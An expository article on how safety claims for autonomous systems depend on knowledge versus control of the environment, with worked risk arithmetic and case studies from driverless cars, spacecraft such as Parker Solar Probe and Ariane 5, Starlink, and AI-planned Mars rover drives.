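# Knowledge of the environment versus control of it in assuring autonomous systems

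## What a safety claim assumes about the environment

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without direct human control, such as a driverless car, a self-steering spacecraft or an office delivery robot. Engineers can't show that such a system is safe everywhere, only that it is safe under stated conditions. If those conditions don't hold, the demonstration no longer applies. For example, a car that drives well on a dry motorway may be dangerous on ice.

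Either knowledge or control can support an assumption about a system's surroundings. Engineers may know enough about the surroundings, from physics or measurement, to predict that the assumption will hold. Or someone may be able to make it hold, with a fence, a locked door or a rule that others must obey. Where one kind of support is weak, the other can sometimes take its place.

### Safety cases and operating domains

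Engineers usually set out a safety claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) divide the case for an autonomous system into two top-level claims, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it stays safe when it ends up outside that context. Both claims depend on someone having written down the limits of the operating context.

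A safety claim depends on environmental assumptions, which are statements about the surroundings that must be true for the claim to hold. For cars, these assumptions define the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate safely. Shakeri's *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the ODD as a subset of everything the vehicle could meet on the road, and gives the example of an ODD restricted to motorways, with no pedestrians and speeds up to 60 km/h. Each condition is either true or false at a given place and time, and the car is inside its ODD exactly when all of them are true. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "operational domain model" for the same idea in any autonomous system. The counterpart for ships is the operational envelope, which also covers operation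 under human control.

Suppose the office robot detects obstacles with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces, and its ODD mentions "walls" and "doors". Hawkins and colleagues point out that this is too coarse, because LiDAR may fail to detect a translucent wall. The ODD has to specify the material, and the environmental assumption is then that every wall and door on the robot's route is opaque. If the office manager has a glass door fitted on that route, the safety case no longer applies, even though the robot hasn't changed. However, an ODD can also have too many elements, which makes the number of combinations too large to analyse.

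For conventional equipment, the boundary is often easy to monitor. If a machine works within a certain temperature range, a cheap sensor can show when the room leaves that range. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that monitoring the written boundary is not enough for software that has learned from examples, because the conditions it depends on may differ from those its designers wrote down. In their illustration, an image-recognition program labels street art on a building as a bus. An ODD that covers road layout and weather does not exclude murals, so the system can be within its written ODD even when it is outside the conditions in which it works. They propose probing the trained software to map its actual domain, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

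Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, want assumptions that the system can check while it runs. Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from every other object. The designers look for a condition that guarantees this distance and that the car can check from things it tracks, such as the speeds of nearby vehicles and the state of the traffic lights. The car monitors the condition and, if it stops holding, can move to a fallback state, for instance by pulling over and stopping. Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases, and they concede that for rush-hour traffic in a city it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

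### How a false assumption adds to the risk

Write A for the environmental assumption. Harm can happen with A true or with A false, so

P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not A) × P(not A).

A safety case typically concentrates on P(harm given A). The other quantities are harder to pin down, but P(A) and P(harm given not A) are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in place of both gives an upper bound:

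P(harm) ≤ P(harm given A) + P(not A).

Suppose the robot's makers show that, with opaque walls and doors, the chance of it injuring someone in a year is one in a million, and that the chance of somebody fitting a glass door during the year is one in a thousand. The bound on the chance of injury is then 0.000001 + 0.001 = 0.001001, about a thousand times the figure in the safety case, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a glass door. Making the robot ten times safer around opaque walls and doors would lower the bound by less than 0.1%, while halving the chance of a glass door would lower it by almost half.

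This is a worst case, because the robot will not necessarily hurt anyone when it meets a glass door. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the full equation to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. There, A is the statement that the scientists' argument is sound, which is broader than an assumption about the environment, but the arithmetic is the same. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. With the same figures for the robot, including one chance in a thousand of an injury once a glass door is in place, the total risk is about two in a million.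 A good fallback state lowers P(harm given not A) without changing P(not A).

When a safety argument concludes that a risk is tiny, allowing for the possibility that the argument is flawed raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Most safety cases for dangerous machinery are of this kind. For risks in general, Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the danger.

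An assumption about the environment is also more likely to fail the longer the system operates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems that carry mathematical safety guarantees, illustrates this with a model of the world that has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A guarantee proved from that model holds over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. An assumption with a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any given hour therefore has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing over a thousand hours of operation.

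### Knowledge and control

The safety claim then depends on P(not A), the probability that the assumption is false. Knowledge gives grounds for believing that this probability is small, while control makes it small. For example, the robot's makers might find from the building's maintenance records that nobody has fitted a glass door in twenty years. This knowledge supports the assumption but doesn't change the chance of a glass door. They might instead exercise control by getting the office manager to agree that no door changes without their approval, which lowers the chance if the manager keeps to the agreement.

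The literature has no settled name for the distinction. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to stating it when they remark in passing that engineers have built adequate models of the world by hand in settings where "the operating environment is known or controllable". Their examples are controllers for aircraft and for self-driving cars, but they do not say how much each relies on knowledge of the environment and how much on control of it.

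A knowledge basis can itself be physical or statistical. Physical knowledge comes from laws and mechanisms, which, where they apply, also cover cases nobody has observed. An engineer who knows the heat sources in a room can calculate an upper bound on its temperature without having watched it for years, even if the room hasn't been built yet. Dalrymple and colleagues credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with bringing bridge failures below 0.4% per decade, after about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Laws are not sufficient by themselves, since they describe how a situation develops from a starting point that someone still has to observe.

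Engineers can also allow for what they do not know by adding a margin. A structure that withstands twice the expected load should be safe under the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this mostly fails for software. A margin works only if engineers can identify the stress and the system's behaviour changes smoothly as that stress rises. Software tends to fail on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so surviving a heavy load is little evidence that it will handle the next unusual input correctly.

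Engineers gain statistical knowledge by running the system or watching its surroundings for a long time, counting problems, and inferring how often they arise. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes clear that testing a system also measures its environment. Software does not wear out, so whether it handles a given input correctly is fixed when it is written. Its failures look random only because the environment supplies inputs in an unpredictable order. A failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its environment.

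### What failure-free operation can show

The most favourable result a test can produce is no failures at all. How much does that establish? Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% level, set this chance equal to 5%:

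(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The bound p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that have not yet appeared. If none of 1,500 patients has a given reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500.

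A car that has driven a million miles without a failure "probably" fails less than once in a million miles, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. "Probably" is about right. The standard formula, which Kalra and Paddock apply to autonomous vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, gives the confidence in this claim as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where R is the chance of driving one mile without failure and n is the number of miles driven. With R = 1 − 10⁻⁶ and n = 10⁶, C is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. A car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without failure 37% of the time, and one that fails twice as often would do so about one time in seven. Reaching 95% confidence takes three million failure-free miles, and 99% takes 4.6 million.

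The 63% is confidence in the classical sense. It describes how often a test of this kind would catch a car that doesn't meet the standard, not the probability that this car meets it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses that "confidence" means something radically different in the Bayesian sense. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence, which gives a probability for the claim itself. Littlewood and Strigini work out that, for an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge, a failure-free period of any length gives an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free, so the million clean miles would give an even chance of another million.

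The testing needed to establish the rate of rare, serious events soon becomes unmanageable. Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they do no worse than the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Distances on that scale seemed out of reach when the paper was written, with Google's test fleet at 1.3 million miles, but have since become attainable. Waymo (2026), the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reported more than 220 million autonomous miles up to the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas. The evidence on deaths alone is still thin, because only two or three would be expected over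 that distance at the national rate.

Littlewood and Strigini cite a far stricter requirement for civil transport aircraft, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even that rate allows roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating it through testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single unit. Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to the first failure would be more than a million years for one unit and 114 years for 10,000 units tested together.

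Anyone who makes a claim this strong must get most of the support for it from somewhere other than the test. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure, but is willing to test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the claim before testing begins. That prior belief needs a scientific foundation beyond the thousand hours of testing.

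### The condition that future use resembles the test

All of these figures hold only if future use resembles the test. A systematic difference between the two is called distribution shift, and no number of incident-free miles protects against it. Dalrymple and colleagues include this condition in their own example, where the million miles count only "when deployed in the same operating domain". They add that the domain can change even if the car stays on the same roads, because human drivers may get used to autonomous cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. The system's presence would then have changed the environment on which its safety case depends.

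The trials must also be independent, and a large fleet can fail to meet this condition without anyone noticing. For example, if a thousand cars all drive through the same mild winter, their trials cover only one winter's conditions.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to predict reliability in one environment from reliability measured in another, because there was no accepted measure of how demanding an environment is for software. Researchers have since found ways to give the earlier evidence some weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has run safely in one setting and moves to a related one. They discount the earlier record, add any evidence from the new setting, and draw the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with the assessor's partial prior knowledge. *The Impact of Operational-Data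 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, staged deployment, in which the operator limits exposure at first and extends it as safe operation accumulates. Someone still has to judge how similar the two settings are, and the soundness of the discount depends on that judgement.

When Waymo expanded to Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. This is evidence that their safety carries over from one city to another, but it took millions of miles of driving in Atlanta to establish. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the record offers little evidence of how they would perform on a mountain track. Restricting the cars to mapped roads is a form of control, because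 it keeps future use close to the conditions Waymo has measured.

### Four combinations

Knowledge of the environment and control of it are both matters of degree. Treating each as either present or absent gives four kinds of setting, and most real places lie between these extremes.

| | Somebody controls the surroundings | Nobody controls the surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The surroundings are well known** | A fenced factory cell | Deep space |
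| **The surroundings are poorly known** | An unfamiliar organism in a sealed laboratory | A building that has just collapsed |

In a factory cell, a robot arm works behind a fence on parts of known size and weight. The engineers know what is inside because they put it there, and the fence keeps other things out. If a month of testing shows no failures, the operator can keep conditions similar the next month. Control lowers P(not A) directly and also keeps the statistical knowledge from going out of date.

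Engineers cannot control the environment of deep space. They cannot turn down the Sun's radiation or move a planet. But they can compute the effects of gravity with great accuracy, and they have measurements of the radiation. The assumptions in a spacecraft's safety case therefore have to rest on knowledge of the environment, and that knowledge is good enough to support them for much of what the craft will meet.

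The reverse is true when the organism is in the laboratory. Biologists may have no idea what it would do in a river or a human lung, but they can still make a safety claim, because the claim is about a sealed room with filtered air and a locked door, where staff decide what the organism comes into contact with. The claim relies mostly on control, but it always requires some knowledge too. Somebody has to know that the filters stop particles of the organism's size and that people do not prop the door open on hot days. Barriers can also fail, and their failure rate becomes part of P(not A). The advantage of relying on control is that a filter is much easier to understand and test than a living organism.

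When a search robot enters a collapsed building, neither knowledge nor control of the environment can support a safety claim. The laws of mechanics apply to the rubble, but nobody knows how the slabs lie or which of them are bearing the load. There is no record of earlier operation in the building in its present state, and nobody outside can prevent a further collapse. Any figure for P(not A), the probability that the assumption about the environment is false, would be a guess, and without a figure the upper bound on the risk can be as high as 1. Engineers can still make the robot light and slow, which lowers P(harm given not A) and requires no claim about the rubble.

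## How spacecraft are assured in an environment nobody controls

After launch, a spacecraft's builders can rarely repair it and cannot control its surroundings. They still build probes that run for decades, largely because they know what conditions the craft will meet. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, part of a body of guidance on assuring autonomous systems, describes a spacecraft's local environment as "relatively simple and well-understood" compared with that of most robots on Earth. Far from any planet, a spacecraft has almost nothing to hit and meets none of the pedestrians or glass doors that a robot on Earth may encounter.

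The York guidance adds that a space system includes the ground stations and the people who use the data, as well as the spacecraft. Its example is a satellite that detects wildfires by itself and alerts the emergency services. The main hazards are that firefighters respond too late, or that an alert sends them to a place with no fire. Both depend on conditions on the ground, such as the season and the speed of the data network. The project's requirements covered Oregon in daytime but did not specify the time of year, although the landscape changes with the seasons. The simulation covered one strip of Oregon on one day in September. Knowledge of space can support the claim that the satellite will survive in orbit, but the claim that its alerts are right in January needs separate evidence.

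### What follows from laws and what follows from rates

Gravity is the best understood part of a spacecraft's environment. *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, by Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, describes how operators traditionally control a probe with timed commands, such as turning a thruster on at a given second and off again 2.3 seconds later. This works only if the operators can predict the conditions the probe will face when it carries out the commands. They can do this for a probe cruising between planets, because the equations of celestial mechanics account for most of what changes. If something doesn't match the prediction, the probe abandons the sequence, shuts down most activity and waits for new instructions. This is a good fallback in deep space, where a coasting probe is very unlikely to hit anything while it waits.

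Solar storms are different. Physicists understand roughly how an eruption on the Sun disturbs the space around Earth, but they can't give the date of one years ahead, so designers have to work with rates. According to the National Weather Service, the most severe class of geomagnetic storm occurs two or three times in an average 11-year solar cycle. If such storms came at random at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years would be

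P = 1 − e^(−λT).

For a five-year mission, this gives a chance of between 60% and 74%. But the storms cluster around the peak of the cycle, so the chance also depends on the launch date. Given these odds, a safety case can't reasonably assume that no severe storm will occur. It usually assumes that no storm will be worse than a stated level, and the craft has to survive anything up to that level.

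The same formula applies to micrometeoroids, which are grains of rock and dust travelling at many kilometres per second. The expected number of dangerous hits is the rate per square metre, multiplied by the craft's area and its time in space. If grains large enough to pierce the craft's wall hit each square metre once in a thousand years on average, a craft with 10 square metres of wall will take an average of 0.05 such hits in five years, so it has about a 5% chance of at least one. Larger grains are rarer, so a thicker wall lowers the chance. The designers can't control the dust, but they know how its frequency falls with size, so they can work out how thick the wall has to be.

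### From the specification to the test chamber

Engineers start with an environment specification, which sets out the radiation, heat, vacuum and vibration that the craft will meet in each phase of the mission. Vibration is usually worst during launch, while radiation damage builds up over years. They then model the craft's response, such as how warm a battery gets when one side of the craft faces the Sun and the other faces empty space. They add a margin to the result, design for the larger figure and test the hardware beyond the loads they expect in flight. The general test standard of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center calls for shaking a new design at 3 decibels above the expected level, which is twice the vibration power. It also calls for running the equipment in a vacuum chamber at temperatures about 10 °C beyond the predicted extremes.

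During the chamber test, engineers compare the measured temperatures with the thermal model's predictions and correct the model where they disagree. No chamber can reproduce a whole mission, so the safety case relies on the corrected model for conditions the engineers could not create on the ground.

Radiation shows how a margin works. Suppose the models predict that a computer chip will absorb 10 kilorads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years behind its shielding, with 6 coming from particles trapped in Earth's magnetic field and 4 from solar storms. With a margin factor of 2, a common choice, the chip must withstand 20 kilorads. The engineers irradiate samples from the same production batch and accept the batch only if the samples still work at that dose. If the trapped particles deliver the predicted 6 kilorads, solar storms could deliver up to 14, three and a half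 times the forecast, before the chip exceeded its tested dose.

The protection a factor of 2 gives depends on how accurate the prediction is. Suppose the true dose is equally likely to be above or below the prediction, falls within a factor of 1.4 of it about two-thirds of the time, and has errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A dose of twice the prediction is then ln 2 / ln 1.4 ≈ 2.06 standard deviations out, and the chance of exceeding it, which is P(not A) in the risk formula, is about 2%. If the true dose falls within a factor of 2 of the prediction, rather than 1.4, two-thirds of the time, the same margin leaves a chance of about 16%, and the engineers would need a factor of about 4.2 to get back to 2%. Better knowledge of the environment therefore lets them use a smaller margin for the same level of safety.

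Margins of this kind work because damage accumulates smoothly as the dose rises. Littlewood and Strigini found that software mostly fails to meet this condition. Margins don't help when a single particle flips a bit in the computer's memory, which can happen on the first day. Engineers handle that with error-correcting memory, or by running several computers and comparing their outputs, because one particle is unlikely to upset two computers in the same way at the same moment.

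Software has to be tested on situations rather than loads. NASA's *HR-39* requires crewed spacecraft to be able to keep their critical functions running without help from Earth. The accompanying guidance recommends simulating normal, abnormal and boundary conditions, but the difficulty is in thinking of the right ones.

### Parker Solar Probe

On 24 December 2024, NASA's Parker Solar Probe passed within about 6.9 million km of the Sun's centre. Before Parker, the record was about 43 million km, set by the Helios 2 probe in 1976. No laboratory could reproduce the intense sunlight, hard vacuum and speed of about 190 km per second together, so engineers tested parts of the craft instead. To test an instrument that looks out past the heat shield, they used modified cinema projectors to simulate sunlight.

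They could calculate the heat in advance. Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, so at 6.9 million km it is about 475 times as strong as at Earth, or roughly 650 kilowatts per square metre. A plate that faces the Sun and is insulated at the back warms up until it radiates as much heat as it absorbs:

αS = εσT⁴,

where S is the strength of the sunlight, T is the plate's absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant, and α and ε measure how well the surface absorbs sunlight and emits heat. For a perfectly black plate α and ε are equal, and T comes to about 1,840 kelvin, or 1,560 °C. Parker's shield has a white coating that absorbs much less. NASA expected it to reach about 980 °C on the closest pass and had designed it for about 1,430 °C, while the instruments in its shadow stayed near room temperature.

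Because T rises with the fourth root of S, a 10% error in the predicted sunlight would change the shield's temperature by only about 30 °C. The shield would reach its design temperature only if the sunlight were more than three times as strong as predicted, which the inverse-square law rules out. The coating's absorption was less certain, because it could increase as the coating darkened with age.

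The mission plan allowed for this uncertainty. Parker's first pass, in November 2018, was at 24.8 million km, where sunlight is 36 times as strong as at Earth. Six flybys of Venus over the next six years brought its orbit closer to the Sun. Parker had to work the first time at each new distance, but the engineers could compare their predictions with measurements before each hotter pass. This resembles the staged deployment of driverless cars, except that the engineers could use a physical law to extrapolate from one stage to the next.

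Parker also had to keep itself safe without help from Earth. A radio signal takes about eight minutes to reach Earth from the Sun, and the probe was out of contact during the closest pass, so controllers learned only on 26 December that it had survived. If the shield tilted too far, sunlight would reach the equipment behind it. Light sensors near the edge of the shadow detect this, and the onboard software turns the probe back. The usual fallback in deep space, switching almost everything off and drifting, would destroy the probe.

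Scientists sent the Parker Solar Probe into the Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, because they did not understand it. The corona is far hotter than the Sun's surface, but it is so thin that it transfers little heat to a spacecraft. To show that the probe would be safe, engineers needed good knowledge of what could destroy it, above all sunlight, but they could leave much of the rest of the environment unexplained.

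### Where the knowledge basis failed

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software carried over from Ariane 4. The software ran in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned this unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This was useful on Ariane 4 if the countdown stopped at the last moment, but it served no purpose on Ariane 5.

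The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

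Engineers had considered this kind of error. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the velocity-related value on Ariane 4. However, the project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit against it. The supplier rigorously tested the hardware in environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the planned flight would have exposed the fault.

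The engineers had planned the trajectory themselves, so they did not lack knowledge of the environment. Their environmental assumption failed because they carried it over from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5 without checking it. By reusing it, they created a distribution shift that Ariane 4's successful flights could not reveal. The backup did not help either, because duplicate units protect against random faults, and a design error affects both units when they receive the same input.

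SpaceX lost 38 Starlink internet satellites in February 2022 because of a gap in knowledge of the environment. On 3 February, it released 49 satellites into an orbit that dipped to about 210 km, and planned to raise them to 550 km with their own thrusters. A minor geomagnetic storm heated the upper atmosphere, which expanded, so the air at that height became denser. Drag increased in proportion, and 38 satellites fell back and burned up.

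Forecasters had predicted the storm, and SpaceX had allowed for denser air but underestimated the increase. Its engineers expected density to rise by roughly 50%, based on a model fitted to past measurements. *Space Weather Environment During the SpaceX Starlink Satellite Loss in February 2022*, a 2022 analysis on which SpaceX engineers worked with US government forecasters, compared that model with a simulation based on the physics of the atmosphere. The simulation gave densities 40% to 80% higher than the model's at the lowest points of the satellites' orbits. In the simulation, the storm raised density by 50% to 125%, depending on place and height. Increases of that size are common even in minor storms.

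Not everyone accepts this explanation in full. Berger, Dominique and colleagues, in *The Thermosphere Is a Drag*, also blame drag, but estimate that the increase in density at 210 km altitude was "at least 20%–30%" over the previous nine days. Guarnieri, Tsurutani and colleagues note that military tracking never picked up 32 of the 49 satellites and argue that none of the published mechanisms explains such an immediate loss. If they are right, a better density forecast might not have saved most of the satellites.

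The low release height made the satellites vulnerable to drag, but it limited the consequences for everyone else because dead satellites at that height soon burn up instead of remaining as debris. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US communications regulator that it still releases satellites at an average height of around 300 km, where few other spacecraft operate, and checks them before raising their orbits.

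The software on the probe Deep Space 1 failed even though the surroundings were as expected. In May 1999 NASA used the probe to test Remote Agent, an AI program that worked out its own actions from goals instead of following timed commands. Freed and colleagues report that NASA had planned to give it full control for the whole mission, then reduced this to partial control for two weeks when nothing critical was due. During the experiment, the part of the program that carried out plans deadlocked, meaning that processes were stuck waiting for one another. Controllers on Earth intervened, and the program completed its remaining goals a few days later.

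Errors like this depend on the exact order of events inside the computer, so ordinary testing often misses them. Before the flight, researchers had used model checking, which works through the possible orders of events in a model of the software, to find several in another part of Remote Agent. A later study concluded that more automated tools would very likely have caught the one that occurred in flight. In the risk formula, the environmental assumption A was true. The problem was in P(harm given A), since the program could deadlock however precisely the orbit was known. Restricting when the program ran and how much it controlled kept the harm small.

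### Orbits shared with other operators

Many of the objects a satellite might hit near Earth are other satellites that their operators can steer. *Space is getting crowded. Here’s the latest satellite report* (Whitt, 2026) reports more than 31,000 tracked objects in low Earth orbit as of October 2026. There were more than 15,800 working satellites, over 10,000 of them Starlinks.

Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, estimated how often these objects would come dangerously close if nobody steered them. They treated the satellites in a layer of space like the molecules of a gas, so that the rate of encounters is

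Γ = ½ n² A v V,

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the area within which a pass counts as dangerous, v is the typical relative speed and V is the volume of the layer. For the busy layer around 550 km, they took n as 2 × 10⁻⁷, A as 300 square metres and v as 10 km per second. With a layer 30 km thick, this gives one encounter about every 11 days. Because n is squared, doubling the number of satellites makes encounters four times as frequent.

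Thiele and colleagues estimate that the expected time to a possible collision across all of low Earth orbit was 5.5 days in June 2025, down from 164 days in 2018. They count two satellites passing within 10 metres as a possible collision, even if they don't touch. The figures still show that safety in these orbits now depends on continual steering.

SpaceX reported 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres by its satellites in the six months to the end of May 2026. In the six months to May 2022 the figure was 6,873, according to *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026), and debris from a single Russian anti-satellite test caused more than 1,700 of those. The number rose thirtyfold partly because the fleet grew and SpaceX lowered the collision probability at which a satellite moves, so orbit has not become thirty times as dangerous. SpaceX's threshold is now 3 in 10 million, against an industry standard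 of 1 in 10,000.

A manoeuvre lowers the probability of a collision but does not remove it. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, puts the remaining risk at about one in a million per manoeuvre (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). He expects the Starlink fleet to have made a million manoeuvres by as early as June 2027. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision over that many manoeuvres would be about 63%. Lewis's figure looks high for the current threshold, because a satellite now moves even when the risk is already below one in a million. With a remaining risk of 3 in 10 million per manoeuvre, the chance falls to about 26%.

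These sums are only as accurate as the collision estimates they use. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that the estimates are highly inaccurate because operators cannot predict changes in air drag, a problem SpaceX also had in 2022.

Operators can't work out each other's plans from physics. SpaceX complained that many operators do not publish where their satellites are heading, that some change course without notice, and that some published trajectories are physically implausible. One Chinese satellite accounted for 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres in the half-year. SpaceX has an interest in blaming others, and Bela reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Chinese side has its own safety complaints about rival constellations. *Averting 'Gravity'*, a 2026 paper on the limits of collision avoidance, cites evidence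 from Starlink data that one manoeuvre can trigger a cascade of others within a single large constellation.

Some close approaches are deliberate. *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* (Wall, 2026) describes a Russian satellite closing in on a private American one that Ukraine probably uses. The gas calculation assumes that objects move independently, so it can't give the chance of a deliberate approach.

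Operators can replace some of this missing knowledge with agreements. When another operator's satellite has to cross the Starlink orbits, SpaceX typically arranges for that satellite to move early if it needs to, and keeps the right to move its own satellite later. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved out of the way of a Starlink satellite fewer than 20 times in the half-year. Lewis would go further and keep the constellations in orbits that do not cross. This would be a form of control, but he acknowledges that the first company to occupy an altitude would shut out the rest.

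### Rover drives planned by a language model

Mars has no traffic, and its rocks don't move. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how the laboratory used this predictability to test a new kind of planner. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Claude did this using the same kinds of data, including orbital photographs and slope maps.

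Knowing the terrain made it possible to plan the route in advance. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can steer it around a rock in real time. But a boulder field photographed from orbit will almost certainly be in the same place when the rover arrives, and no other vehicle will cross the rover's path. Nobody can be that sure what a car will meet on a city street from a photograph taken a month earlier.

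However, pictures don't show everything. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got permanently stuck in a sand trap. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a smaller gap in the data for the new drives. Images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not received, gave a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and the engineers adjusted the route there. Anthropic calls the changes to the plans minor.

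Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its projected positions and possible hazards. This let them assess the plan without understanding the model that produced it. A drive plan is a fixed list of commands, so they could inspect it and reject it before the rover moved. The replica is based on years of experience with the real rover, but it can only reveal hazards that are in its data. If the terrain data missed a patch of soft sand, the simulation would miss it too. Perseverance also has its own navigation system for steering around obstacles between waypoints, which gives some protection against errors in the plan.

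The drives are very weak evidence about Claude's reliability as a planner. With no failures in two independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 78%, from (1 − p)² = 0.05. Since the engineers corrected the route before the rover followed it, the two successes reflect the whole process of planning, simulation and human review, and don't show how often the model's plans would succeed without the checks.

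## How control of the environment makes autonomous systems safe to run

On Earth, designers can often control what a machine encounters when they can't predict it. They can keep people out, make everyone follow the same rules, or run the machine only in certain places and at certain times. The engineers who checked Perseverance's route, by contrast, could not change the terrain on Mars. Control helps most where the surroundings are hardest to predict. For example, nobody can forecast exactly how a visitor will behave next to a robot arm, but a fence that keeps visitors away from the arm makes the forecast unnecessary.

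According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), most autonomous systems in use today run under significant constraints, even those engineers describe as "real-world". The report grew out of a 2024 workshop with 30 participants, so this is expert judgement rather than a count of deployed systems. In one of its examples, a robot that maintains a solar farm works inside a fence and has little contact with people, whereas household robots have no such protection and have to cope with children and pets. Farrell and colleagues regard many of the constraints as deliberate and appropriate because they make it feasible to certify and deploy a system.

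### Fences, rules and geofences

The fence around a factory robot usually has a gate with a switch that stops the arm when somebody opens the gate, so the arm's software doesn't have to recognise people. Before doing maintenance, a technician locks the power switch off with a personal padlock so that a colleague can't restart the arm while the technician is inside.

Driverless metros separate trains from people and other traffic across a whole city. The trains typically run in tunnels or on viaducts, with no level crossings. On Line 14 in Paris, which opened in 1998, doors along the platform edge open only when a train has stopped behind them. Nuremberg's driverless lines have no platform doors. Instead, sensors monitor the track beside the platform and stop the trains if somebody falls onto it. This avoids rebuilding the stations, but safety depends on detecting a person in time.

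Where physical barriers can't be built, rules can sometimes keep vehicles apart instead. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives early railways as an example of safety through procedure, because they adopted signalling rules to keep two trains off the same stretch of track. Air traffic control does the same for aircraft. In US airspace between 18,000 and 60,000 feet, aircraft need a controller's clearance and must carry a transponder, a radio that reports their identity and altitude. Controllers generally keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. An autopilot can therefore hold its course without being able to detect other aircraft. Ships also follow common rules, though usually without a controller directing each one.

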